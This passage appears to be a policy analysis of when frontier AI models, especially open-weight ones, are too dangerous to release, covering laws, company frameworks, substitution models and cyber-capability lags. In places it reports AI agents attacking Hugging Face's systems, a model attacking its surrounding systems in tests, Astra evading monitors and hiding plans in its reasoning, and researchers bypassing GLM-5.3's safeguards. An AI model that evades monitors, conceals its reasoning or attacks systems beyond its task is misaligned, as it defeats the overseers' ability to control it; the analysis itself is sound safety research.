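California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk mainly by the size of the harm. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

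New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, similarly defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through such a weapon or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

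Neither definition depends on whether the harm can be undone. An attack that destroys $1.2 billion worth of equipment counts under California's definition, even if insurers pay for all of it and the owners replace it within months. Stealing and publishing millions of medical records is irreversible, but it may not count because the loss isn't mainly of property.

The words "single incident" in California's law are a bigger problem for open-weight models. If 30 groups used the same downloaded model for separate attacks that each killed three people, 90 people would die, but no single incident would come close to 50 deaths. Harm could well build up this way when a developer can't withdraw a model, because no one can prevent the later attacks after seeing the first few. An epidemic that starts from one release of a pathogen would presumably count as a single incident, so the definition suits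 biological threats better than repeated misuse.

Defining harm by deaths and dollars makes the laws easier to apply, because a court can establish afterwards whether an incident killed more than 50 people, while experts could argue for years about whether its effects were irreversible. A clear numerical limit also makes it easier to see who has to do what under these laws, which mostly require developers to publish their safety practices, follow them and report incidents.

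The reporting deadlines are also clear, but they are long compared with how quickly an attack may spread. California allows developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's act allowed 72 hours. Under the European Code, providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 for some other harms. In the *Internet Quarantine* simulations, defenders had between 20 minutes and three hours to react to a worm like Code Red. An official who learns of a fast attack two days later can help with the recovery and warn others, but cannot help contain it.

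### A framework for open weights

The laws and company frameworks above mostly assume that a developer can still control its model. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework by Tse and colleagues for models that developers can no longer control because the weights are public. They started with an existing risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and looked for every measure that stops working once the weights are public. They then replaced those measures with ones that act before release or don't depend on the developer.

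They judge a model on four dimensions. The deployment environment is where people use the model and under what oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including malicious users, human error and the model's own misalignment. Enabling capability is what the model makes possible without additional safeguards. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it, for example by securing networks and screening DNA orders. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed society's resilience.

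Resilience matters much more here than in OpenAI's framework. If hospitals learn to patch their systems within hours, the same hacking ability becomes less dangerous, and developers could reasonably publish more. Tse and colleagues add that open weights can increase resilience by giving defenders better tools. But this reduces the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities.

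Tse and colleagues write of the resilience of the "receiving society" at the time of release. This is difficult to apply to public weights, because resilience differs from place to place and the weights can be downloaded almost everywhere. The receiving society is then every society, including those that can't patch software quickly or treat many patients at once. It also includes future societies, since the files will still be available if defences get worse.

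For the threat source, the framework distinguishes four types of users:

| Type of user | What they can do with public weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing tools and published jailbreaks |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit it on a single machine |
| Professional teams | Retrain it fully and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's own expertise, data and computing power |

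A provider can try to keep some of these people from using a hosted model, but a public release gives all of them access at once. People who retrain a model to remove its safeguards can sometimes get the model to write the harmful examples they need, instead of collecting them themselves.

### The case for lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues argue that, because of these differences, an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. The provider of a hosted model reduces the risk by monitoring use and closing accounts. Without these safeguards, the same capability is more likely to lead to harm.

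As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people try to misuse a hosted model. The provider stops 90 of them, and each of the other ten has a 2% chance of causing severe harm, so the expected number of severe incidents is 0.2. If the provider publishes the weights and can't stop anyone, all 100 have that 2% chance, and the expected number rises to 2. To bring it back to 0.2, the model would have to be so much less useful to them that each person's chance fell to 0.2%. If publication also doubled the number of people who tried, the chance would have to fall to 0.1%.

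The right adjustment could be much smaller. If the provider of the hosted model stopped only 20 of the 100, publishing the weights would increase the expected harm by a quarter. The argument for a lower threshold is therefore strongest where hosting safeguards work well. Tse and colleagues leave the size of the adjustment to an overall judgement, which is understandable given how little anyone knows about these rates. But this also means two developers could follow the same framework and reach very different decisions about the same model.

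Developers also risk counting the loss of a model's built-in refusals twice when they lower a threshold. Tse and colleagues want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model after fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This test already accounts for the lost refusals, so any further lowering of the threshold should reflect only what the test leaves out, such as the lack of monitoring and the larger number of possible attackers. A developer that has tested only the released version needs a wider margin.

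### Three zones

The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the model and any modified version of it, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release, access for approved researchers, or hosting the model while evaluation continues. In the red zone, the model poses a risk that the framework treats as unacceptable, for example in biological threats or cyberattacks, and the developer suspends the release.

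In the yellow zone, developers of hosted models check customers' identities, filter requests and answers, and control where people use the model. None of these measures works reliably once the weights are public. For public weights, the yellow zone therefore mostly means that a developer keeps some control for longer and publishes in full only when the model qualifies as green. This is probably the most useful part of the framework, because it makes publication, the irreversible step, depend on the strictest test.

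If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend it. Tse and colleagues say the response must then move to the wider ecosystem, such as download sites, hosting companies and defenders. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up over several releases, even if each increase looks acceptable on its own. A developer that judges each release separately might never notice when the total risk becomes too high.

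### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

Tse and colleagues discuss how open weights affect misuse and accidents. They leave out loss of control and systemic risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these risks worse than they are with proprietary models. They plan to cover them if such evidence appears.

This is a defensible description of past incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on hosted models, and nobody has documented a large population of independent AI agents running on downloaded weights.

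It is less convincing as a basis for deciding what to publish. OpenAI could switch off the models behind that attack, but nobody could switch off independent copies like those in Palisade's chain. This doesn't show how likely a loss of control is, but it is a strong reason to expect that open weights would make one harder to end. The framework uses this kind of reasoning for misuse, telling developers to consider the worst an attacker could do and not to wait for an attack.

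The decision also creates an inconsistency. The unacceptable outcomes that the framework adopts from the earlier one include loss of control. A developer would therefore have to suspend the release of a model that crossed the threshold for loss of control, but the framework has no analysis of how publication changes the risk or how far to lower that threshold. The developer can use evidence that arrives after publication only for its next model.

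### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can define irreversible harm well and still be free to decide that its safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment from 2025, called the framework's second version better structured than the first and praised its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The assessment also raised moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

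The text of the framework supports the main criticism. It requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not define "sufficiently" with a number or standard of proof. Safeguards may include monitoring that catches malicious users within "an acceptable time frame", which is also undefined. A group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

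OpenAI can also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of any model that reached a Critical threshold in its safety framework until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model got that far. The first such model was Astra, which OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 might have critical cyber capabilities. By then it had paused some frontier training because of the Hugging Face incident, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Smaller-scale training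 and evaluation continued under stricter controls. On 18 August OpenAI was still saying that it would update the framework.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first determination.

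The evidence for that judgement was substantial but incomplete. When tested with requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring had to catch the other 8.5%. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards attacked the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to, and was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning.

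Another reason to accept the release is that OpenAI hosts the model and can restrict or withdraw it if the release turns out to be a mistake. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first. The same evidence would be much weaker support for publishing Astra's weights.

Whether OpenAI kept its 2025 commitment depends on how one reads it. The company slowed down and added safeguards, but it did not stop all development, and it decided for itself when the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

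Companies can also change these documents whenever they like. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February as a "voluntary framework", and by 8 July it had reached version 3.4. Frequent revision lets a company learn from its mistakes, but it makes any single threshold a less reliable promise. The laws in California and New York add some outside pressure, because developers can face penalties for not following their published frameworks, but they leave most of the content to the developers.

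### The frameworks beside outbreaks and worms

Epidemiologists and researchers who study computer worms estimate how fast something spreads and how soon a response has to work. The AI frameworks and laws mention many of the same properties but rarely require anyone to measure them. The biggest gap is speed, since the European Code includes whether harm could outpace the response as a factor but sets no figure, and the laws set deadlines only for reporting to officials.

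| Text or model | Spread | Detection | Response time | Recall | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak model of Fraser and colleagues | Reproduction number | Share of transmission without symptoms | Time between infections, delay before isolation | Not possible | Isolation, quarantine and contact tracing |
| Worm simulations of Moore and colleagues | Attempts per second, number of vulnerable machines | Part of the reaction time | 20 minutes to three hours for a worm like Code Red | Not possible | Blocking first, a patch later |
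| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Ease of transmission, for new biological threats | Monitoring, as one possible safeguard | "Instantaneous" harm, with no figure | No test, but publishing weights can require a new evaluation | Whether feasible measures exist |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Growth in the volume of cyberattacks | A model's ability to avoid discovery | No figure for stopping harm | Inability to shut down a model counts as loss of control | No test |
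| EU Code of Practice | Reach and cascades | Not among the six characteristics | Speed compared with measures to reduce harm | The Commission can request it under the AI Act | Difficulty of reversal |
| California's SB 53 | No test | No test | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Evading control counts as one route to catastrophe | No test |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | No test | No test | Report within 72 hours | No test | No test |
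| Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework | Redistribution of modified copies | Indirect signs, since the developer can't see use | Pace of defence compared with pace of capability | Not possible after release | Societal resilience |

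## What is gained by holding back a capability that others may soon have?

A developer can't make a model's weights private again after publishing them, so waiting has a value of its own because it lets the developer decide later with better information. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for wild land that its owners could preserve or develop, and Claude Henry reached much the same result independently. Henry also showed that the common mistake of treating an uncertain outcome as if its average were certain leads people to choose the irreversible option too often.

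An AI developer that holds back a model can't stop a rival from publishing a similar one, and if the rival does, the delay may have achieved nothing. A forest owner who is deciding whether to cut down the trees can usually stop other people from cutting them down first.

### Waiting for better information

Suppose that publishing a model brings society 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that the model can enable an attack in the second period that does 15 units of harm. Nobody can tell at the start whether the model can enable the attack, but tests will show whether it can before the second period begins.

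| Choice | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 1 | 1 − (10% × 15) = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the tests, then publish if the model is safe | 0 | 90% × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |

Waiting is better than either of the first two choices, because it gives up a benefit of 1 in the first period but saves an expected 1.4 in the second. A developer that compared only the first two would publish now.

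Now suppose that a rival publishes an equally capable model before the tests finish, with probability s. Society then gets the second-period benefit and runs the same risk of an attack whatever the first developer does, so the expected total is −0.5. Waiting is therefore worth:

0.9(1 − s) − 0.5s = 0.9 − 1.4s

Waiting is worth more than publishing now, which has a value of 0.5, only when s is below about 0.29. If the rival is certain to publish, waiting prevents nothing and society loses one period of benefits.

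The example counts costs and benefits to everyone, not just the developer, and weights both periods equally. It also assumes that the attack would do the same damage whoever published the model, that the tests are perfect, and that nobody prepares for an attack during the delay. The last two assumptions matter a great deal. If the tests missed a share m of dangerous models, waiting without a rival would be worth 0.9 − 1.4m, so the tests would have to catch at least 71% of dangerous models to make the delay worthwhile. If defenders used the delay to halve the damage from an attack, waiting would be better until s reached about 0.62.

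The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), pointed out that precautions can cause irreversible losses too. For example, a patient might die because a hospital's security staff lacked a model that would have found the flaw an attacker used. In the example above, a 4% chance that waiting leads to a loss of 10 would cancel the whole advantage of waiting. Sunstein's objection is a good reason to count irreversible losses on both sides, but the two choices still aren't equally irreversible, because a developer can end a delay as soon as the evidence changes.

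### Marginal risk

The probability s applies to a rival that might publish. If the rival has already published, the developer can ask how much risk its own release would add to what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call this the marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask researchers to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences before estimating what an open model adds and how easily defenders could cope with it. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to estimate the marginal risk.

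Comparing a new release with an existing tool is fair only if the existing tool gives the same person the same capability for the same purpose. A criminal may not be able to rely on a hosted model, because the provider would close their account. A model that finds software flaws may not be able to carry out a whole attack. A release can therefore add almost no risk from a government that has its own advanced models, but a large risk from a novice.

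The main reply is Tse and colleagues' warning that small increases can add up. Suppose each new open-weight model makes attacks 5% more likely to succeed than the best one before it. Each release looks harmless compared with the last, but after 20 releases attacks are about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. A fixed baseline would reveal this increase. OpenAI's framework uses one, comparing new risks with what people could do with the tools of about 2021. But a fixed baseline also counts risk that other developers have already created, which a single developer can't remove by holding back. Developers therefore need to compare a release with current tools to judge its effect, while governments need the fixed baseline to see how far the total risk has risen.

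Developers can also misuse the idea by counting substitutes that don't exist yet. Suppose two developers care only about the public good, and each thinks the other has a 50% chance of publishing. In the earlier example, waiting is then worth 0.2, so both publish and society gets 0.5. If each could rely on the other to wait, society would get 0.9. Each developer's forecast leads it to publish, which helps make the other's forecast come true. An existing substitute is therefore a much better reason to publish than an expected one.

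### Who does a delay hold back?

When a rival releases a capability, some groups benefit sooner than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distill a hosted model, buy resold access or use a foreign model. Opportunistic adversaries mostly act only when access is easy. Defenders, including hospitals and the volunteers who maintain shared software, often lack the alternatives that sophisticated adversaries have.

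Commey gives sophisticated adversaries and defenders each a rate, λ, at which they obtain an adequate substitute for the withheld capability. His starting values are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits (1/λ) are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, 61% of these adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing at the start would therefore have given the capability to the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders. Opportunistic adversaries with no other route to the capability would gain the most from publication.

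That doesn't settle whether to publish. Commey adds up the benefits and harms of each policy over time, giving a harm one year away about 30% less weight than the same harm today. He then subtracts an irreversibility term, a one-off penalty for losses that arise because nobody can recall the copies. This penalty is zero for controlled access, 0.38 for open weights with safeguards and 0.52 for open weights with hardly any, in his model's units of welfare.

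In the simplest version, there can be a substitution rate above which publishing is better than keeping control. Let K be the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. Let G be the net value of everything else that publishing changes, including wider benefits, better defence, opportunistic misuse and the irreversibility term. If ρ (rho) is the discount rate, Commey's threshold can be rearranged as:

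λ* = ρ(K/G − 1)

With his discount rate of 0.35, and with G equal to a fifth of K, the threshold is 1.4 a year. Publishing is then better if adversaries would need less than about 8.6 months, on average, to find a substitute. If a larger irreversibility term reduced G to a tenth of K, the cutoff would fall to about 3.8 months. If it reduced G to zero or below, publishing would be worse however quickly adversaries found substitutes. G could easily be that low for an AI model that helps people make a contagious virus, but that result depends on how large someone has decided beforehand the irreversible loss is, which the calculation can't determine.

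### How much depends on the assumptions

Commey's fuller model compares four policies. With his starting values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model for 1.72 years and then publish it with safeguards. He warns against reading this as a recommendation, because the longest period he allowed was two years. Publishing immediately with safeguards scored only slightly worse. Controlled access ranked third, and publication with minimal restrictions ranked last.

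He also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a period for defenders first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges he chose. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations, and with wider ones in 32.3%. Some of the inputs mattered more than the adversaries' speed:

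| Input | Controlled access best, lowest quarter of the range | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' substitution rate compared with defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Risk of a serious failure in the controlled system | 25.8% | 12.7% |

In Commey's model, the number of careless or opportunistic people who would misuse a capability matters more than whether determined attackers will get it anyway. People who argue about release often concentrate on the determined attackers. Researchers have not measured either factor well.

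The model also leaves out the value of waiting that Arrow and Fisher described. The developer chooses a policy at the start and never revises it, so a delay can help defenders prepare, but the developer can't use it to learn that the AI is more dangerous than anyone thought. This probably makes delay look less useful than it is. Commey also kept the discount rate fixed when he varied the other inputs. At his starting values, withholding prevents about 27% of the discounted harm from sophisticated adversaries. With a discount rate of 0.05, it would prevent only 5%, because most of the discounted harm would then come from the years after they had found a substitute.

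### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nobody has measured how long particular attackers need to find a substitute. The nearest evidence is the time between the release of a leading closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs about as well:

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests of models from January to September 2025 | Cyber capability | 6 to 10 months |
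| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall capability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The July estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 separate hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that network as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers the results from them weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks.

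The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall capability comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026). Barry made the latest estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI. The estimates use different tests, so the apparent rise from AISI's range to Barry's doesn't show that the gap widened again. The gap also varies between models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test, found K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

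Using a comparable capability has also become much cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far in the simulated attack, but on tasks that it and Opus 4.5 always solved, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. For the price of one attempt at such a task with the older closed model, an attacker could now make about 45 with the open one.

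An attacker's wait can differ from the lag between releases. Someone who buys resold access to a closed model doesn't have to wait at all, while someone without suitable hardware may have to wait longer. If the average wait were four to seven months, the adversaries' substitution rate would be 1.7 to 3 a year, two to three times Commey's starting value. In the two-period example, with an average wait of 5.5 months and a constant chance of a rival release, s would pass 0.29 in just under two months. Tests that took longer than that would finish too late to justify the delay by themselves. This applies only to hacking, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

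### Giving defenders a head start

Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the software's developer first and publish the details after an agreed delay. A defender-first window applies the same idea to a model. Selected defenders can use the capability for a while before its general release. They gain a head start only if they finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. If μ (mu) is the rate at which defenders finish and τ (tau) is the length of the window, Commey gives the chance of success as:

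P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

His own example is a one-year window with slow defenders and fast adversaries, and the chance of success is 11%. The same formula gives the other results here:

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to find a substitute | Length of window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 1 year | 70% |
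| 4.8 months | 4 months | 1 year | 45% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 2 weeks | 9% |

In the first case, even if the capability were held back forever, defenders would finish before adversaries found a substitute only one time in nine. Helping defenders work faster would achieve more than holding the capability back for longer.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving it only to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish by itself. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

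In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open-weight models had already caught up. AISI's tests the following month suggest that this claim was somewhat early, since GLM-5.2 still performed like models from before Mythos Preview. But open-weight models were catching up. By the end of August, Z.AI had published GLM-5.3, which built working attack tools in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026).

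The defenders in Project Glasswing therefore had a head start of a little under five months. They used it to find the 10,000 flaws, although people still had to write and install the patches. The median time to fix a critical flaw is 43 days, so five months is long enough for many organisations, but not for those that never install patches.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use the model at first. The company had trained the model to find flaws, but its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that its cyber ability grew faster than expected. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*,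 knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons.

Z.AI also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. It released the weights on 28 August. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the licence allows commercial use. The licence requires a security review only of organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so the requirement is unlikely to apply to criminals.

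Two weeks was enough to run more tests and perhaps repair a few urgent flaws, but it was much too short for most defenders to benefit. If installation times follow Commey's model, which has a median of 43 days, only about 20% of organisations would install a patch within two weeks, even if it were ready on the first day. Z.AI also named the publication date in advance. A delay is more valuable when the developer will extend it if the tests go badly, and a fixed date makes an extension harder.

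Fasano and colleagues later got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but they agreed with CAISI, a government body, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Refusals that a skilled attacker can remove still have some value because they may deter casual users, but they will deter fewer if simple techniques can get around them.

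Blanco reports that by 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but five weeks is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine. In November the NCSC linked a rise in attacks partly to cheap open-weight models, although the attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses.

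### Export controls

A government might try to make waiting worthwhile by slowing down rivals. The United States has tried controlling both models and the chips needed to train them. A January 2025 rule covered some closed model weights but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, exempted published weights. Four months later, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

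In June 2026 the department instead applied export controls to hosted models, in the order that took Fable 5 offline. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the order imposed a licence requirement, which also covered foreign people inside the United States. The order did not restrict models that other developers had published or would soon publish, and defenders lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

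Controls on open weights would be harder to design. Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little to prevent domestic misuse. The controls also couldn't bind foreign developers. Since Z.AI and Moonshot are Chinese, an American ban on publishing weights would hardly have delayed GLM-5.3 or K3. It would have reduced the number of American substitutes without bringing s close to zero.

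American officials have also considered acting against Chinese models directly. Lawfare reported that the Treasury Secretary had described sanctions as "on the table" and that there was talk of making companies liable for hosting such models. Such measures could push customers of American hosting companies towards other models and might discourage casual misuse, but a criminal group that had already downloaded the weights could carry on as before. This is the problem Commey describes, in which a restriction delays law-abiding defenders more than the adversaries it targets.

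Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most plausible one, because a developer needs many of them to train a new model and can't copy them like files. Chip controls may slow the next model, but Commey points out that they can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing one it has already trained. They may also do less to slow specialised abilities than general progress. Z.AI gained all of GLM-5.3's new cyber ability by further training the same base model it had used for GLM-5.2.

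### Keeping a model inside the company

The most restrictive choice, short of not training the model, is to keep it for internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to keep future models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Some expected a technical solution, while others doubted there was one.

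A developer that keeps a model internal can still delete every copy, unless someone has stolen one. Withholding the model may also delay substitutes, because outsiders can't use its answers to train a competing model, as they could after a hosted release. The developer can still share some of the benefits. If it used the model to prove a theorem, for example, other people could use the proof without having the model.

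A model kept internal can still do harm outside the company. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that helped attack Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic argues that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

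Internal use also limits who can learn about the danger. When a company offers a model to the public, outside researchers can test it, and faults show up across millions of conversations. When a company uses a model only internally, the public depends on the company's tests and on what it chooses to disclose. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. Their claim is hard to check because they were anonymous, but it is a good reason to want outside testing of internal models.

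The most serious difficulty is that a delay may not produce the information it is meant to. Mills's sources described advanced models that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it. In the two-period example, even without a rival, waiting stopped being worthwhile once tests missed more than about 29% of dangerous models. If models become better at deceiving the people who test them, a developer could wait for months and still not know whether release was safe. It would then need better tests more than a longer delay, and if it couldn't develop them, it would have to either accept the risk or not release the model at all.

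## Which observable properties should trigger stricter controls?

A developer that can't fully trust its tests of a model can still use facts about the outside world, such as how quickly hospitals install patches or whether doctors have a vaccine. These facts help it judge whether anyone could contain the effects if the tests were wrong. The eight properties below come from epidemiology, research on computer worms, developers' safety frameworks and the debate over open weights. No published framework combines all eight, so the list is a new synthesis and not an established standard.

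| Property | How to measure it | Who can measure it | How reliable the result is | Whose work it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies beyond recall | Check whether anyone outside the developer holds the weights | The developer, download sites | High for publication, low for theft | Solaiman, Toh and Jain |
| Capability after worst-case modification | Remove refusals, train the model for the dangerous task, add tools and test again | The developer, or a government institute with access to the weights | Moderate, because a better attacker may get more out of the model | Wallace and colleagues |
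| Reproduction number of running copies | Count the new copies each copy starts before defenders remove it | Testing organisations, hosting companies | Low, because nobody has measured it against active defenders | Fraser and colleagues, METR |
| Spread before detection | Find the share of past or simulated spread that happened before anyone noticed | Health services, network operators | Good for known diseases and worms, low for new threats | Fraser and colleagues |
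| Response time compared with spread time | Time drills and past responses, and simulate the spread | The organisations that would respond | Fairly good for worms, low for new threats | Moore and colleagues |
| Existence and deployment time of a remedy | Check vaccine stocks, clinical trials and patching records | Health agencies, software companies | Good for known threats | OpenAI, Tse and colleagues |
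| Time to an adequate substitute | Compare closed and open-weight models on the same tests | AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI | Moderate for hacking, low elsewhere | Commey |
| Number of actors newly enabled | Compare people's success with and without the model, and estimate how many would try | Researchers who run trials, intelligence agencies | Low | Hong and colleagues |

The number of actors a capability newly enables is especially hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a kind of trial in which novices attempt a simulated series of steps with and without a model. This measures how much the model helps one person, but not how many people would try. Zhang wants developers to specify in advance which attackers they are considering, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise, a developer might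 test students for a week and draw conclusions about a funded team that has a year.

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment explains why the number of people with the expertise matters so much in biology. Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and hardly any of them want to. As an invented example, suppose one person in a million wants to and one in 10,000 has the expertise. If the two are unrelated, about one person in the world fits both descriptions. If a model raised the share with the expertise to one in 100, about 80 people would.

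### How the properties combine

A severe effect is uncontainable if the response takes longer than the harm:

D + P + C > H

The response time is the sum of D, the time needed to detect the problem; P, the time to prepare a countermeasure; and C, the time to apply it to enough copies, machines or people. H is the time from the start of the spread until severe harm occurs. If no countermeasure is possible, P is infinite, and the effect cannot be contained however slowly it spreads.

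The coverage a countermeasure needs depends on the reproduction number, R. Preventing a share q of new cases reduces R to R(1 − q), so the spread shrinks only if q is greater than 1 − 1/R. Responders have to prevent more than half of new cases if R is 2, and more than 90% if R is 10. In the latter case, a response that reaches only the big hosting companies may never be enough.

The rule fits Slammer, which infected most vulnerable machines before network operators could block it. A model's capability affects how severe the harm is and how soon it comes, but D, P and C depend mostly on other people.

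Published weights cannot be recalled, though other countermeasures may remain. The number of actors who gain the capability affects how often responders will face an attack. The time until an adequate substitute is available determines how much a developer can achieve by holding back, but it doesn't affect containment.

Every sudden harm fails the test, however small. A single bomb kills people before anyone can respond, yet few would restrict a widely useful model because it slightly raised the risk of one bombing. The time calculation doesn't measure severity, so someone has to decide first how much harm counts as severe.

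### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that can find flaws in common software and write working attacks. Attackers might exploit a flaw within hours, but the median time to fix one is 43 days, which is much too slow to prevent break-ins at organisations that haven't patched.

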